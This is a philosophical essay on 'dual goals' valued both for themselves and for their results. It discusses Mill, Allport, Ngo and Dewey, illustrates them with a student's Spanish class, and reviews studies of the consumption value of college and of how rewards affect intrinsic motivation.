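These things are hard to call dual goals, because a person pursues a dual goal for both reasons, and here the benefit disappears once it becomes her reason. She might avoid this by thinking about the benefit at one time and forgetting it at another. Ruth might enrol in September because a friend told her that language classes clear the head, and by October be thinking only about verbs. Or somebody else may have the benefit in mind, as when a father sends his daughter to piano lessons hoping that she will come to love the piano and worry less. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that it is useful to have final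 ends. His argument, which bears on paid work, raises the same difficulty.

Neither test distinguishes this kind of goal from health, because both give the same answers for each. Ruth would still want the class if it stopped clearing her head, and she would not swap it for a drug that cleared her head slightly better. To find the connection between her enjoyment and her relief, we have to imagine her without her interest in Spanish. If she were bored, she could still earn the certificate, but she would spend the evening thinking about the hospital. We can assign separate values to the enjoyment and the relief, such as 4 and 2, but she cannot have the relief without the enjoyment.

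### Means that have become ends

Mill also has a theory of how people come to love virtue. He thinks they originally want it, as they want money, only for what it leads to. Money has no more natural appeal than a heap of glittering pebbles, but people associate it with everything it buys, and many come to want it for itself. The desire to own it is often stronger than the desire to use it, and may keep growing as the desires it once served fade. Mill says that money has then become part of the person's happiness, and he gives the same account of power and fame. On the whole, he thinks people are lucky to be made this way, because the pleasures they acquire through such associations can last longer than the primitive ones and fill more of a life.

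Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill contradicts himself. Mill holds that people desire only happiness, which he defines as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore asks whether, if money is part of happiness, the actual coins are part of somebody's pleasant feelings. A sympathetic reader could answer that happiness includes the pleasure of owning the coins, not the coins themselves. But then the miser seems to want his coins for the pleasure they give him, and it is no longer clear that he wants them for themselves.

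Moore also accuses Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable, and this charge matters more for dual goals. When a miser comes to want money as an end, that shows only how he values it. As Langton says of such a man, the thing he loves is still only a means.

The American psychologist Gordon Allport based a general theory of adult motives on the change from means to end. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a student takes a subject because the college requires it or the hour is convenient, and ends up absorbed in it for life. In a third, a good workman cannot do a slipshod job, even when his standards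 cost him money.

Much of Allport's evidence about people consists of sketches like these, which don't establish that a means became an end. The sailor may have loved the sea from his first week on it, in which case his job introduced him to something he would always have wanted as an end.

The rat experiments that Allport cites are more systematic, but they may show only the force of habit. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when they were full. Others, trained to follow a long and difficult path to a goal, kept using it for a time after they had learned a short and easy one. Judged by their behaviour alone, the rats pass both tests, because they carried on when the reward no longer mattered and did not switch to an easier way of getting it.

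Mill describes something similar in people, who may carry out a purpose from habit after they stop desiring it for itself. He adds that habit is no reason to presume a thing is intrinsically good. Both tests therefore have to be about what a person wants, and what she keeps doing is only indirect evidence of that.

William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to a few instincts, had already objected to an earlier version of Allport's idea. If practice turns means into ends, people should most want to use the skills they have practised most. But adults seldom walk or get dressed for the love of it. Allport accepted the point and narrowed his claim to skills that a person is still perfecting. A child learning to dress often does it for its own sake until it becomes easy. Art, science and love can hold a person's interest for life because nobody ever finishes them. If Allport is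 right, Spanish is more likely to become a lasting end than filling in the hospital's appointment forms.

A former means that is no longer useful, such as the sea for the banker, is now only an end. If it is still useful, it is a dual goal, and we can add its two values at any given time, as with health, though the values may change. Ruth's enjoyment might be worth 1 in her first month and 4 by the spring, while the job prospect stays at 18.

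The table applies the tests to a person who values each thing both as an end and as a means.

| Kind of dual goal | Example | Would the person still want it if it led to nothing further? | Would the person swap it for something with slightly better results? | Can one add the two values separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values side by side | Health | Yes | No | Yes |
| Constitutive means | Putting, in a round of golf | Yes if only later effects disappear, perhaps not if the round does | No, but a golfer who hated putting would refuse too | No, because the value of the round already includes the putting |
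| End whose value depends on usefulness | The class, if Ruth enjoys it partly because of the job | Less than before, or not at all | No | Yes, if one measures the enjoyment while the job is on offer |
| Benefit that comes only to people who do not seek it | The class, if it clears Ruth's head only when Spanish interests her | Yes | No | Yes, but the benefit goes if the interest does |
| Former means that is still useful | A subject that a student first took because the college required it | Yes | No | Yes, though the amounts change over time |

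The tests give the same pair of answers for three of the five kinds, so they are better at detecting that a thing is an end than at showing how it is connected to its results.

### Ngo's argument that goals have no terminal layer

If means often turn into ends, the distinction between them may be less fundamental than it seems. Richard Ngo argues that human goals are strategies accumulated over a lifetime, with no underlying "terminal" goals that people pursue purely as ends.

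He compares goals to genes. Suppose a biologist divided genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and terminal ones, a payload that organisms pass down for its own sake. She might class some genes that hardly ever change, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, as terminal. Her scheme would make useful predictions, because other genes do evolve in ways that help to pass the chlorophyll genes on, but no genes are really a payload. Some genes evolved first, and natural selection then favoured later genes that worked well with them. The early genes persist because they are hard to replace without breaking everything that now depends on them.

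In Ngo's account, a child likewise begins with a few early values and finds strategies for satisfying them. Over time these strategies become goals, which require further strategies. An observer could describe the resulting person by recording which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. Ngo goes further than Allport, who thought that means become ends and so still counted some motives as ends. If Ngo's description is complete, goals don't have separate amounts of final and instrumental value, and the two-value claim is false.

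People who replied to Ngo disputed both the analogy and the conclusion. One pointed out that a gene that makes more copies of itself tends to spread, even at the expense of other genes in the same organism. In that sense each gene is its own payload, and the mistake was to look for the payload at the level of evolution as a whole.

A second commenter defended the distinction itself, arguing that instrumental goals depend on beliefs in a way that terminal goals do not. Someone who eats spinach because he thinks it is healthy may stop if he learns that it isn't, and if his belief was false, his goal was mistaken too. His taste for chocolate doesn't depend on such a belief, so he still likes it after learning that it is bad for him.

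Spinach and chocolate really do differ in this way, regardless of how the man acquired his tastes, and Ngo's description in terms of power and replaceability does not obviously capture the difference. The difference is less helpful with dual goals, because three of Ruth's points of enjoyment depend on her belief that the hospital employs interpreters but are still enjoyment.

Ngo's account also seems to predict that people acquire more new ends than they do. Many people work at a job for years and never come to love it. Allport's restriction to unfinished skills could explain some of these cases, since people often master the work in a few months and then repeat it. It cannot explain why some people love an activity the first time they try it, having had no practical reason to try it. Accumulated strategies are probably one of several sources of ends.

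Even if Ngo is right about how goals arise, it doesn't follow that people should welcome the process. One critic compares it to a small research charity that grows into a giant corporation and picks up new goals on the way, such as profit, publicity and beating its rivals. If the founders could let the organization grow and keep it devoted to its original purpose, without any downside, it seems that they should.

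Ngo says he has no formal answer to which goals a person ought to pursue. His informal answer is that goals can gain by trading with each other, and that people should develop compromise goals which keep the most important parts of each. Ruth's class could be such a compromise between wanting better pay and wanting pleasant evenings. But this argument for the class rests on what it does for her other goals. The fact that a goal has taken hold is not itself a reason to keep it, as Mill saw in the case of habit.

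Finally, Ngo thinks that a sharp division between instrumental and terminal goals, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggests a future in two phases. An agent first builds up its power to get what it wants, then uses its resources for whatever it values. He grants that the division does not strictly imply this. In his own picture, people develop their values while gaining resources, so by the time they could reach the second phase, they have goals they did not have at the start.

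Years of working toward a goal can change what a person wants, for better or worse. Mill's miser saved to buy things he wanted, but by the time he could afford them he wanted the savings more. Ruth enrolled to get better pay, but by the time she qualifies she may care more about reading novels in Spanish. Neither could have planned correctly at the start how to use what they gained, because their wants changed along the way.

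## Dewey's argument that means and ends form a continuum

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that everyone's wants change as they pursue a goal, so no one can draw up a complete plan at the start. He concluded that philosophers were wrong to divide the things people value into means and ends. In his view the two form a continuum, because whatever a person reaches as an end becomes a condition of what she does next. He developed this view in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), *Experience and Nature* (1925) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939).

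If Dewey is right, the sorting claim fails for goals in general, and dual goals such as Ruth's Spanish class are only the most obvious examples. His view also casts doubt on the two-value claim, because he held that a thing's worth as an end and its worth as a means help determine each other.

### Valuing, evaluating and the end-in-view

Dewey's account of action starts from impulse and habit. A hungry newborn cries without any idea of being fed. After crying has brought milk a few times, the baby begins to expect it and can then cry in order to be fed. Elizabeth Anderson's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example to explain how, for Dewey, people come to have aims.

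Valuing, which Dewey also calls prizing, is a liking or disliking that includes a tendency to act. It takes no thought, as when a child jumps up and down at the sight of an ice cream. Evaluating, or appraising, means asking whether to value something, and people usually start when something has gone wrong. Anderson gives the example of a woman who cannot digest lactose and who works out that ice cream gives her stomach aches. She could give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. After thinking through each option, she chooses the lactose-free ice cream, because it tastes just as good and pills would be a nuisance. Her judgement amounts to a prediction that if she does this, she will value the result, and she can test it by eating the ice cream. If the test goes well, she has a new liking and knows the reasons for it.

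An end-in-view is an aim, like hers, that guides a person's present action and that she can revise as she goes. Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* illustrates the idea with archery. People first shot and threw things by instinct, noticed the results and liked some of them. Later they set up targets, because aiming made the shooting more effective and more interesting. The archer shoots to hit the target, but he set it up for the sake of the shooting. Dewey therefore says that, strictly, "an end-in-view is a means in present action".

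Dewey also held that a wish becomes an end-in-view only when a person has some idea of the means to it. People had long imagined flying, but in his account they began to aim at it only when they studied how a bird, which is heavier than air, stays up.

Dewey's argument for the continuum, pieced together from the three books, has four steps.

1. Nobody can sensibly appraise an end without considering what it costs to reach and what it will lead to.
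2. Every end, once a person reaches it, is a condition of what happens next.
3. Pursuing an end, and thinking about how to reach it, changes what a person wants.
4. So "means" and "end" are names for roles that things play in an activity, and do not pick out two kinds of thing.

### The cost of roast pork

In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey supports the first step with a story by the English essayist Charles Lamb. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners touch the remains, scorch their fingers, put them in their mouths and discover that roast pork is delicious. From then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and burn the houses down. Dewey argues that if an end's value were independent of the means, this practice would not be absurd, since the owners wanted roast pork and got it. It looks absurd only when we compare the value of the pork with the loss of the houses, and consider less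 wasteful ways to cook a pig.

Anderson gives a less extreme case. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, and her balance is poor. Knowing this, she finds the lake less attractive. A hungry-looking bear on the far bank would give her another reason to stay where she is, because of what would happen after she arrived. It would be irrational for her to treat the lake as a settled end before considering both how she would get across and what would happen afterward.

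Critics of Dewey answer that the distinction between means and ends survives this argument, and they have a point. Suppose the dinner is worth 10 to the owners and a house is worth 500. Burning the house for the dinner leaves them 490 worse off, which is a terrible trade even though they were right that the pork tasted good. To calculate that loss, we need a value for the dinner as well as one for the house.

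A defender of Dewey can reply that people often don't have such figures until they deliberate. Anderson describes a man who normally wants his suits cheap and durable and cares little about style, but now needs one for interviews that could lead to a much better-paid job. He may give style more weight because he has to impress people, or because he expects to care about it more once he can afford it. He may also decide that durability hardly matters, since he will wear the suit only once. He can't rely on his old priorities, because he formed them for other occasions, so he has to decide how much each quality matters as he compares the suits.

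This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deliberation only adds up fixed amounts. The case shows that the two values can change during deliberation, but once the man has decided on his weights, he can still say separately how much he likes the look of the suit and how much he wants it for the interviews.

Dewey's definition of prizing also makes the first step look stronger than it is. Anderson says that a person who finds a thing's drawbacks too great comes to prize it less, meaning that she has a weaker tendency to pursue it. On that definition, any drawback that puts her off automatically reduces her prizing, even if she still enjoys the thing just as much when she has it. The woman with the stomach aches, for example, may like the taste of ordinary ice cream as much as she ever did.

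### Ends as beginnings

Dewey's main illustration of the second step is a ship's voyage. When a mariner reaches port, he stops sailing in that direction and begins to do something else. The port is therefore as much a beginning as an end. Similarly, Ruth's certificate will mark the end of a course and the start of her job applications. Dewey calls ends "endless" because new activities keep producing new consequences, and with them new aims.

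One objection is that the relation between means and end runs in only one direction. Ruth studies to get the certificate, but she will not get the certificate in order to have studied. A thing is also not a means to everything that results from it. A week by the sea may lead to sunburn, but nobody would call the holiday a means to sunburn.

Dewey agreed about cases like the sunburn. In a passage of *Experience and Nature* quoted in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Dewey's Experience and Nature* (2014), he says that causes are means only when someone freely uses them because she sees their connection with consequences she has chosen. The second step therefore shows only that every end has effects, which a sensible person will consider before pursuing it, and that she may be able to use the end as a means to something else. It doesn't show that every end is a means.

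The lack of symmetry is less of a problem for Dewey's argument, because he only needs to claim that one thing can be an end in relation to what came before it and a means in relation to what comes after. Similarly, a woman can be both her mother's daughter and her child's mother, even though motherhood is not a symmetric relation.

An end can also affect the steps that lead to it. Ruth's idea of the certificate influences how she studies in October, although she will not have the certificate until June. Critics say that Dewey is here confusing an end with the plan for achieving it. A plan has to mention means, but the result it aims at need not contain them. Dewey's wording makes the charge more plausible. Anderson notes that by "desire" Dewey means something closer to an intention, or even a plan, and *Human Nature and Conduct* even calls means and ends "two ways of regarding the same actuality".

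Dewey avoids the confusion in *Means and Ends*, his 1938 essay on the politics of the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky. In the passage, which a journal reprinted after his death as Dewey (1964), he distinguishes the end as actual outcome from the end-in-view, the idea of an outcome that a person uses to direct her actions. A man's idea of the house he wants to build, unlike the house itself, is a means of getting it built.

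This defends the claim that an end-in-view is a means, since that claim is about the idea. It doesn't defend the further claim, which Anderson attributes to Dewey, that people lack a complete conception of their end until they know the whole course of action leading to it. If the walker gives up on the log and goes round by the road, most people would say she has changed her plan but her end is still the lake. If her end included the route, she would have a new end every time she tried a different path.

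### How much people care about means

The third step is easier to accept, since means do sometimes become ends, as with Mill's miser. Dewey gives thought a larger role in this change than Mill does. A novice and a connoisseur may like the same object, but the connoisseur can say which features she likes and has enough experience to trust that they deserve to be liked. Working out what is good about a thing can also change what a person likes about it. The man who needs a suit ends up caring more about style and less about price than he did before he went shopping.

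In *Experience and Nature*, Dewey makes the much stronger claim that choosing anything as an end commits a person to "a like love and care" for whatever serves as its means. The obvious objection is that people do not prize means as much as ends. For example, Ruth takes a bus to her class but feels nothing for the bus, and a person can want healthy teeth without loving the dentist's drill.

Dewey's claim is plausible if "commits" is read literally. He would then be describing what it takes to pursue an end seriously, without claiming that people feel as warmly about means as about ends. If Ruth says she longs to interpret for frightened patients but never bothers to learn her verbs, she is not treating interpreting as an end in his sense. But she can take great care over the verbs and still find them dull, so on this reading the claim no longer shows that she values the means and the end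 in the same way.

A related objection is that some means stay outside the ends they serve, whereas Dewey's favourite examples are means that become part of their ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Aesthetics*, he wanted people to treat means as integral parts of the ends they help to fulfil, not as things to discard once the end is reached. In *Experience and Nature* he writes that each stage of an active process leaves a deposit that goes into the outcome. This describes constitutive means well, and some others. Ruth will still use her verbs when she interprets. But she will have no further use for her bus tickets, and a builder takes the scaffolding down when the house is finished.

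Dewey knew that some means are only means. As Hauptli quotes him, wherever means remain "external and servile", the activity falls short of what he calls art, in which means and ends have everything in common. He therefore treats such means as a fault that people should try to correct. In *Educational Values*, he insists that pupils should at some time enjoy arithmetic, as well as poetry, for itself. This is sensible advice about work and study, where people spend much of their lives, but it does not apply to everything. Ruth loses nothing if her bus ride is only a way to get somewhere.

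### Roles that a thing can change

The objections weaken the first three steps, but they still leave support for a modest version of the fourth. The man in the shop likes style for its own sake, and it is also useful for impressing employers. Anderson concludes that whether a quality is instrumental or intrinsic depends on how a person regards it at the time, not on the quality's own nature. People even admire tools for their own sake, as when a carpenter enjoys the balance of a well-made chisel.

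"End" would then name a temporary role, as "guest" does. This evening's guest may be next week's host, but at any particular dinner it is usually clear who is which. Dewey's argument counts against permanently classifying things as means or ends, but it does not show that Ruth cannot say what she wants for itself this evening.

Critics have long objected that if people value everything for its consequences, the explanation of why they value anything never ends. Dewey accepts that deliberation has to stop somewhere, and says it stops when a person simply holds something dear. The walker does not ask whether she should mind being injured, though she might on another day, perhaps because of something that happens on this one. Dewey's account therefore requires that, at any given moment, some of her ends guide her deliberation without being questioned themselves.

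### Dewey's use of "consummatory"

Dewey calls experiences "consummatory" when people find them complete and absorbing in themselves. He begins the third chapter of *Experience and Nature* with feasts, dances, ornaments and storytelling. In their reader's guide, *John Dewey's Experience and Nature*, Brown and Leonov (2025) stress his complaint that philosophers had seldom paid attention to such direct enjoyments and had described them badly when they did.

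Unlike the biologists, Dewey does not require a consummatory experience to come last. He says an ending may be ecstatic, matter-of-fact or tragic, so coming last does not make something good. People also have many good experiences, such as feeling the sun's warmth, before they have aimed at anything. When they remember such an experience and try to have it again, it becomes an end-in-view. In his terms, a consummatory goal is an aim people form from enjoyments they have already had.

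Hauptli adds that consummatory experiences, as Dewey understands them, arise when a person overcomes some difficulty. Water delights someone who is thirsty, but not someone watching it run through a pipe into a reservoir. The drink is therefore satisfying partly because of what came before it. Hauptli summarizes Dewey's position as the view that the value of these experiences is neither instrumental nor intrinsic. The claim that their value is not instrumental recalls Korsgaard's final goods whose value is extrinsic.

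Dewey thought that an experience could be both consummatory and instrumental, and conversation is his clearest example. People talk to get things, because asking for help takes less effort than doing everything alone, but they also enjoy talking for its own sake. Work and play are connected in a similar way. Work gives games and stories their order and plot, and play in turn gives work a sense of beginning and climax.

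Dewey's general reason is that every event has some quality as it happens and also has effects. He says these two features can be distinguished but do not exist separately. Ruth's two-hour class includes both the pleasure of the jokes and the vocabulary she will remember next week, so it would be a mistake to ask which of them the class really consists of.

So far this fits the two-value claim. But Dewey also says that "immediately nothing is better or worse than anything else". He thinks that when we compare things, we compare what they promote and what they hinder. If he is right, it makes no sense to give Ruth's enjoyment of the class a value such as 4 apart from everything it leads to.

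That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. The woman who switched to lactose-free ice cream did so partly because it tasted as good as the ordinary kind. Her experiment depends on this comparison of two immediate enjoyments, because a person cannot find out whether she likes something as much as she expected unless she can tell, at least roughly, how much she likes it. The numbers for Ruth are more exact than any she could give, but Dewey's method relies on rougher judgements of the same sort.

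### Where Dewey and Korsgaard part

Korsgaard keeps the distinction between final and instrumental value, and adds one between intrinsic and extrinsic value. Dewey thinks the first distinction depends on the situation, and that a person may have to redraw it as the situation changes. He also denies that anything has value regardless of context. Korsgaard's regress has to stop at something unconditionally good, whereas Dewey's stops for the time being at whatever the person has no reason to question.

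They can agree about many examples, including the mink coat, but differ about the three points of enjoyment that Ruth would lose if her interpreting job disappeared. Korsgaard counts those points as final value that depends on a condition, whether or not the job ever disappears.

Dewey would ask how anyone knows that Ruth's enjoyment would fall to 1. In his view, argument and imagination can make a judgement of value plausible, but people confirm it only by acting on it. Ruth has never attended the class without the job in prospect. If the hospital abolished its interpreting posts, she might be bored within a fortnight, or she might discover that worrying about the examination had made the evenings less fun. Her answer to the removal test is therefore a forecast, and it could be wrong even if she is clear about what she wants now.

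The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they answer different questions. Korsgaard explains what it means for an end to depend on something else, while Dewey explains why people should expect to revise their beliefs about which of their ends do. Someone could accept Korsgaard's four-way table and still follow Dewey's advice to treat the placement of ends in it as open to revision.

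### Final ends and fixed ends

Dewey's hostility to ultimate ends makes it hard to say what revising our ends is for. He sometimes answered that it is for growth, which he called the only moral end, but that sounds like a final end. Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, thinks Dewey struggled with this tension for most of his career and never resolved it satisfactorily. Richardson thinks a pragmatist can resolve it, and keep the main themes of Dewey's philosophy, by giving final ends a proper role.

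Richardson's solution draws on his earlier book, *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), which argues that people can reason about what to pursue for its own sake. One way is to make a vague end more specific and check whether the result fits with the other things they care about. Suppose Ruth wants to help the patients at her hospital, and she comes to think that, for her, this means making sure those who speak no English understand what the doctors tell them. Explaining a diagnosis to a patient in Spanish is then a constitutive means, because it is what her help consists of.

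A final end is wanted for its own sake, but it need not be a fixed end, which a person refuses to reconsider. Dewey tended to attack both at once, though his arguments mainly count against fixed ends. The roast pork and ditch examples show that it is foolish to refuse to question an end before looking at the drawbacks of pursuing it, but people could still want dinner or a lake for its own sake.

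Richardson's approach also improves on Dewey's treatment of the end and the plan. Learning about the means can change a person's end by making it more definite, which explains why it seems wrong to choose the end first and then think only about how to get it. But some changes of plan leave the end as it was. The walker who takes the road is still going to the lake. If she instead realizes at the ditch that she only wanted somewhere quiet to sit, and sits down there, she has learned something about her end.

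### What this means for a list of a person's ends

Suppose that in September Ruth lists "a post as an interpreter" under "ends" and "Spanish class" under "means". In January she spends a day with the hospital's interpreters and learns that they work many nights and often have to pass on bad news. Her list is still an accurate record of what she thought in September, but she made it before she knew what the post involved. On Dewey's account, she could not yet settle what the post was worth to her. She should treat each entry as a hypothesis and expect to correct some of them when she acts on them.

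Dewey saw a further danger in any short list. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he compares a person with one all-important end to someone who holds a finger close to his eye and concludes that it is bigger than the mountain it hides. He thought statesmen and captains of industry commonly reason like this, as everyone does when they want one thing intensely, picking out the consequence they like and ignoring the others. If Ruth judged her year only by the interpreting post, she might not notice that she had stopped seeing her sister. Adding "time with my sister" to the list would fix that omission, but no list can include effects that nobody has thought of yet.

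Anderson explains why Dewey would also reject the idea that the right list is the one Ruth would write if she knew everything relevant. Circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live, so the information is never complete. Learning what is worth wanting is itself part of a good life, and someone handed the finished list at twenty would miss that learning.

Some lists can still be useful. Richardson points out that even if people always deliberate within a particular situation, they might still share certain essential goods, and each sensible end-in-view might be a specific version of one of them. Health and friendship are plausible candidates. Entries this general could stay on Ruth's list for the rest of her life, but she can't use them to decide whether to enrol for the spring term. If an entry is precise enough for that decision, she may have to cross it out by Christmas.

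## Education enjoyed for its own sake

Schools have to decide in advance how much each subject is worth. A timetable may give arithmetic five hours a week and music one. Many educators of Dewey's day justified such differences by assigning each subject its own purpose. They held, for example, that languages and history trained the memory and laboratory science trained observation. In Chapter XVIII of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey rejects this approach, arguing that a subject's worth as a means depends on the situation in which it is used. Science can serve an army, a factory or a hospital, or mark a person as educated, and he thinks it arbitrary to call any one of these its real purpose.

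He advises that pupils should at some time enjoy every subject, even arithmetic, for its own sake. He warns that those who never enjoy a subject will be handicapped when they need it as a tool, because they will miss some of what it can do.

Dewey holds that education is itself a way of living well, and that the various studies are part of it, much as putting is part of golf. This is a philosophical claim that no experiment could settle. His remark about the handicap, however, is a prediction about how well people later use what they learned. If two girls do long division equally well at eleven, one because she likes it and the other because her father rewards her with sweets, and Dewey is right, the first should make better use of division at thirty. He offers no data, and it would not be enough to show that children who like arithmetic are better at it, since children also come to like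 what they are good at.

Pupils do not have to know what a subject is for. Dewey says a class absorbed in Latin needs no list of its benefits, just as a hungry child needs no lecture on nutrition. If a pupil is bored by arithmetic, the teacher should let her discover that something she already wants to do depends on numbers, rather than promise her distant benefits. When pupils do enjoy a subject, Dewey allows one further question: since time is short, is there something else that is also worth doing for itself and is more useful? To ask this is to treat school subjects as dual goals, and answering it requires at least a rough estimate of how useful each subject is, as well as a judgement that pupils enjoy it.

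### Schooling as consumption and as investment

Economists have tried to measure both the later earnings that schooling brings, which they call its investment value, and what students get out of it at the time, which they call its consumption value. Lazear (1977), in *Education: Consumption or Production?*, asked why people with more schooling have higher incomes. Schooling might raise their wages, or people with higher incomes might buy more schooling, as they buy more of most things. Lazear treated education as a joint product that can yield higher wages and satisfaction at once.

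Some studies compare the schooling people choose with the schooling that would pay best. When people stay in school longer than would pay best, the researchers conclude that students get something from school besides money. *College as Country Club* (Jacob, McCall and Stange, 2018) points out a weakness in this method. A student who loses money by studying archaeology may have been bored by every lecture and chosen the subject only to become an archaeologist.

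Their own method uses students' choices of college. They combined surveys of the American high-school classes of 1992 and 2004 with records from 1,235 four-year colleges. In their model, each student picks the college that suits her best, given its price, distance from home, academic quality and amenities, which include dormitories, sports and student activities. If a college attracts more students after it raises its spending on amenities, the researchers infer that students value them. They convert that value into money by comparing the increase with the effect of a change in price. Because they follow the same colleges over time, they can also separate the effect of this spending from that of lasting attractions, such as a famous name.

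On average, students would pay about 0.14% more for a college that spent 1% more on amenities. Only students with high test scores would pay more for extra spending on teaching.

To get these figures, Jacob and colleagues had to put each kind of spending under one heading, though they concede that some of it may be both consumption and investment. Colleges that spend more on student services, for instance, tend to have higher graduation rates. A bigger problem for anyone interested in Dewey's claim is that a student's enjoyment of a good lecture comes under teaching, so it does not count as consumption. The high scorers may want better teaching because it leads to better jobs or because they enjoy it, and they would choose the same college either way.

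Aucejo, French and Zafar (2023), in *Estimating Students' Valuation for College Experiences*, surveyed more than 1,500 Arizona State University students about hypothetical versions of college that lacked some features. Students would pay 8.1% of the annual net cost of university to have social activities on campus, and 4.2% to have classes in person instead of online. Poorer students valued social life much less, mainly because they had less time and money for it. The figure for in-person classes mixes pleasure with usefulness, since a student may dislike online classes because she expects to learn less in them.

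### What students' spending suggests

Gong, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *The Consumption Value of College*, try to measure the benefits of college life all at once, without listing them. They start from the fact that people's spending roughly doubles when they leave college. Economists expect people who can borrow to even out their spending, so that an extra dollar does them about as much good in one year as in the next. If students could borrow more and choose not to, college is presumably giving them things they would otherwise buy, from concerts to a game of frisbee on the lawn. For a student who can borrow as much as she wants, and leaving out interest and impatience, the condition is:

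U′(C + V) = E[U′(C′)]

C is what she spends in a year at college, C′ is what she will spend in a year after leaving, and V is the consumption value of college. U′ is the satisfaction she gets from one more dollar, which falls as she consumes more. E is the probability-weighted average over the futures she thinks possible.

The data come from 300 students who entered Berea College in Kentucky in 2001. Berea takes mainly students from lower-income families and gives them all full-tuition scholarships. In 2001 dollars, the students wanted to spend about $7,500 a year, including room and board, and graduates spent about $14,400 in their first year after college. If students had known exactly what they would spend later, V would be the difference, or about $6,900. But uncertainty about the future also gives students a reason to spend cautiously. Allowing for that, Gong and colleagues estimate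 V at between $4,300 and $5,200 for the 124 students with the necessary data from both periods.

Those lower figures are based on the assumption that students predict their earnings correctly on average, but these students did not. In their first year, their middle forecast for their starting pay averaged about $44,000, while graduates earned about $20,000. If the equation describes a student who expects to be so well off and still does not want to borrow, she must already be getting a great deal from college. When Gong and colleagues use the students' own forecasts, V comes to about $14,300 a year.

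They have good reason to prefer the higher figure, because people base their spending on what they expect to earn. Still, an estimate that roughly triples when the assumptions about pay change is not a precise measure of enjoyment. Other changes mattered less. For example, leaving out 120 students who might have refused a loan simply because they dislike debt lowered the estimate by only about $200. Separately, about 80% of students said they enjoyed life at college more than they would enjoy life outside it.

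V differs from final value, however. It includes free transport around campus, which students value mostly because it gets them somewhere. It leaves out any benefit that does not reduce students' demand for things on sale, and Gong and colleagues give the example of pride in attending college. For the same reason, it would often leave out the pleasure of following a proof. Dewey describes an intrinsic good as one that nothing else can replace, whereas V counts only benefits that money could replace.

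Timing causes a further mismatch. A graduate who reads Homer with pleasure for forty years enjoys for its own sake something she learned at college. But her enjoyment comes too late to count as consumption at college, and nobody pays her a wage for it.

### Certificates for drawing

Gong and colleagues add four years of consumption value to the expected gain in lifetime earnings, which raises the average return to college from 52% to about 62%. Adding the two is reasonable for students as they are now, but a school may not be able to raise one without changing the other, because rewarding people for an activity can change how much they like it.

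The classic experiment is Lepper, Greene and Nisbett's *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). It studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew for a promised "Good Player" certificate, others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third group got nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out during free play without offering certificates. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who got the certificate as a surprise.

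The results for the surprised children show that the harm came from drawing in order to get a certificate, not from receiving one. Lepper and his colleagues suggested that a child who draws for a certificate comes to think of drawing as something she does for a prize. The children who expected certificates also made poorer drawings, according to judges who did not know which group each drawing came from. This gives some support to Dewey's view that people do a thing less well if they treat it only as a means to something else, though a child hurrying to earn a certificate is very different from an adult who never enjoyed drawing.

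Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Their main measure was how long people continued an activity when they were free to stop and no reward was on offer. They report effects as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. The effect was −0.40 when people got a reward just for doing the task, −0.36 when they had to finish it, and −0.28 when they had to do it well. At −0.40, the average rewarded person spent less time on the activity than about two-thirds of the unrewarded people.

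Reported interest changed less, with effects of −0.15 when people were rewarded for doing the task and −0.17 when they were rewarded for finishing it. Praise increased both the time people spent and the interest they reported.

Cameron and Pierce, however, had concluded from their own meta-analysis in 1994 that rewards did limited harm and that this harm was easy to prevent. Their opponents accused them of leaving out critical experiments and important differences between cases, and Cameron and Pierce replied that they had included every relevant study. Much of the dispute was about dull tasks, which Cameron and Pierce had combined with interesting ones. Deci and his colleagues concentrated on activities that people found interesting, because rewards can't reduce people's interest in a task if they had none to begin with.

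Cameron, Banko and Pierce later analysed dull and interesting tasks separately in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*. Rewards made people more willing to continue with dull tasks. They did harm when the task was interesting and the reward was tangible, promised beforehand and only loosely tied to how well people did. The experiment with children and felt-tip pens met those conditions, so the two sides agree about the case that matters most for dual goals. A gold star might reduce a boy's interest in a book he was already reading, though it may do no damage if he gets it for learning a multiplication table he hates.

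The prospect of an interpreting job need not spoil Spanish for Ruth. An interpreter uses Spanish all day, whereas a ribbon has nothing to do with drawing, and hearing that a hospital needs her skill may affect her more like praise than like a prize. Dewey's advice to teachers fits this distinction. He wanted a pupil to see that arithmetic helps with something she cares about, which is different from paying her to do sums.

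The experiments cast doubt on the removal test as a way of measuring what an activity is worth as an end. In the free-play session, the researchers took away the reward and watched whether the children kept drawing. All three groups had liked drawing to begin with, but the children who had worked for a certificate now drew about half as much as the others. How much they drew without the reward was therefore a poor guide to how much they had valued drawing before anyone promised them a certificate.

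### The certificate without the study

The removal test also has to account for what students give up to take a whole degree. Suppose a student gets $14,000 worth of enjoyment from a year at college but could earn $18,000 in a job. If employers stopped caring about degrees, she would leave, even though she likes college a great deal. The test should therefore be whether she would still want the year if she gave up nothing for it. The substitution test has its usual weakness here, since a student who turns down a correspondence course leading to the same jobs may doubt that she would learn as much that way.

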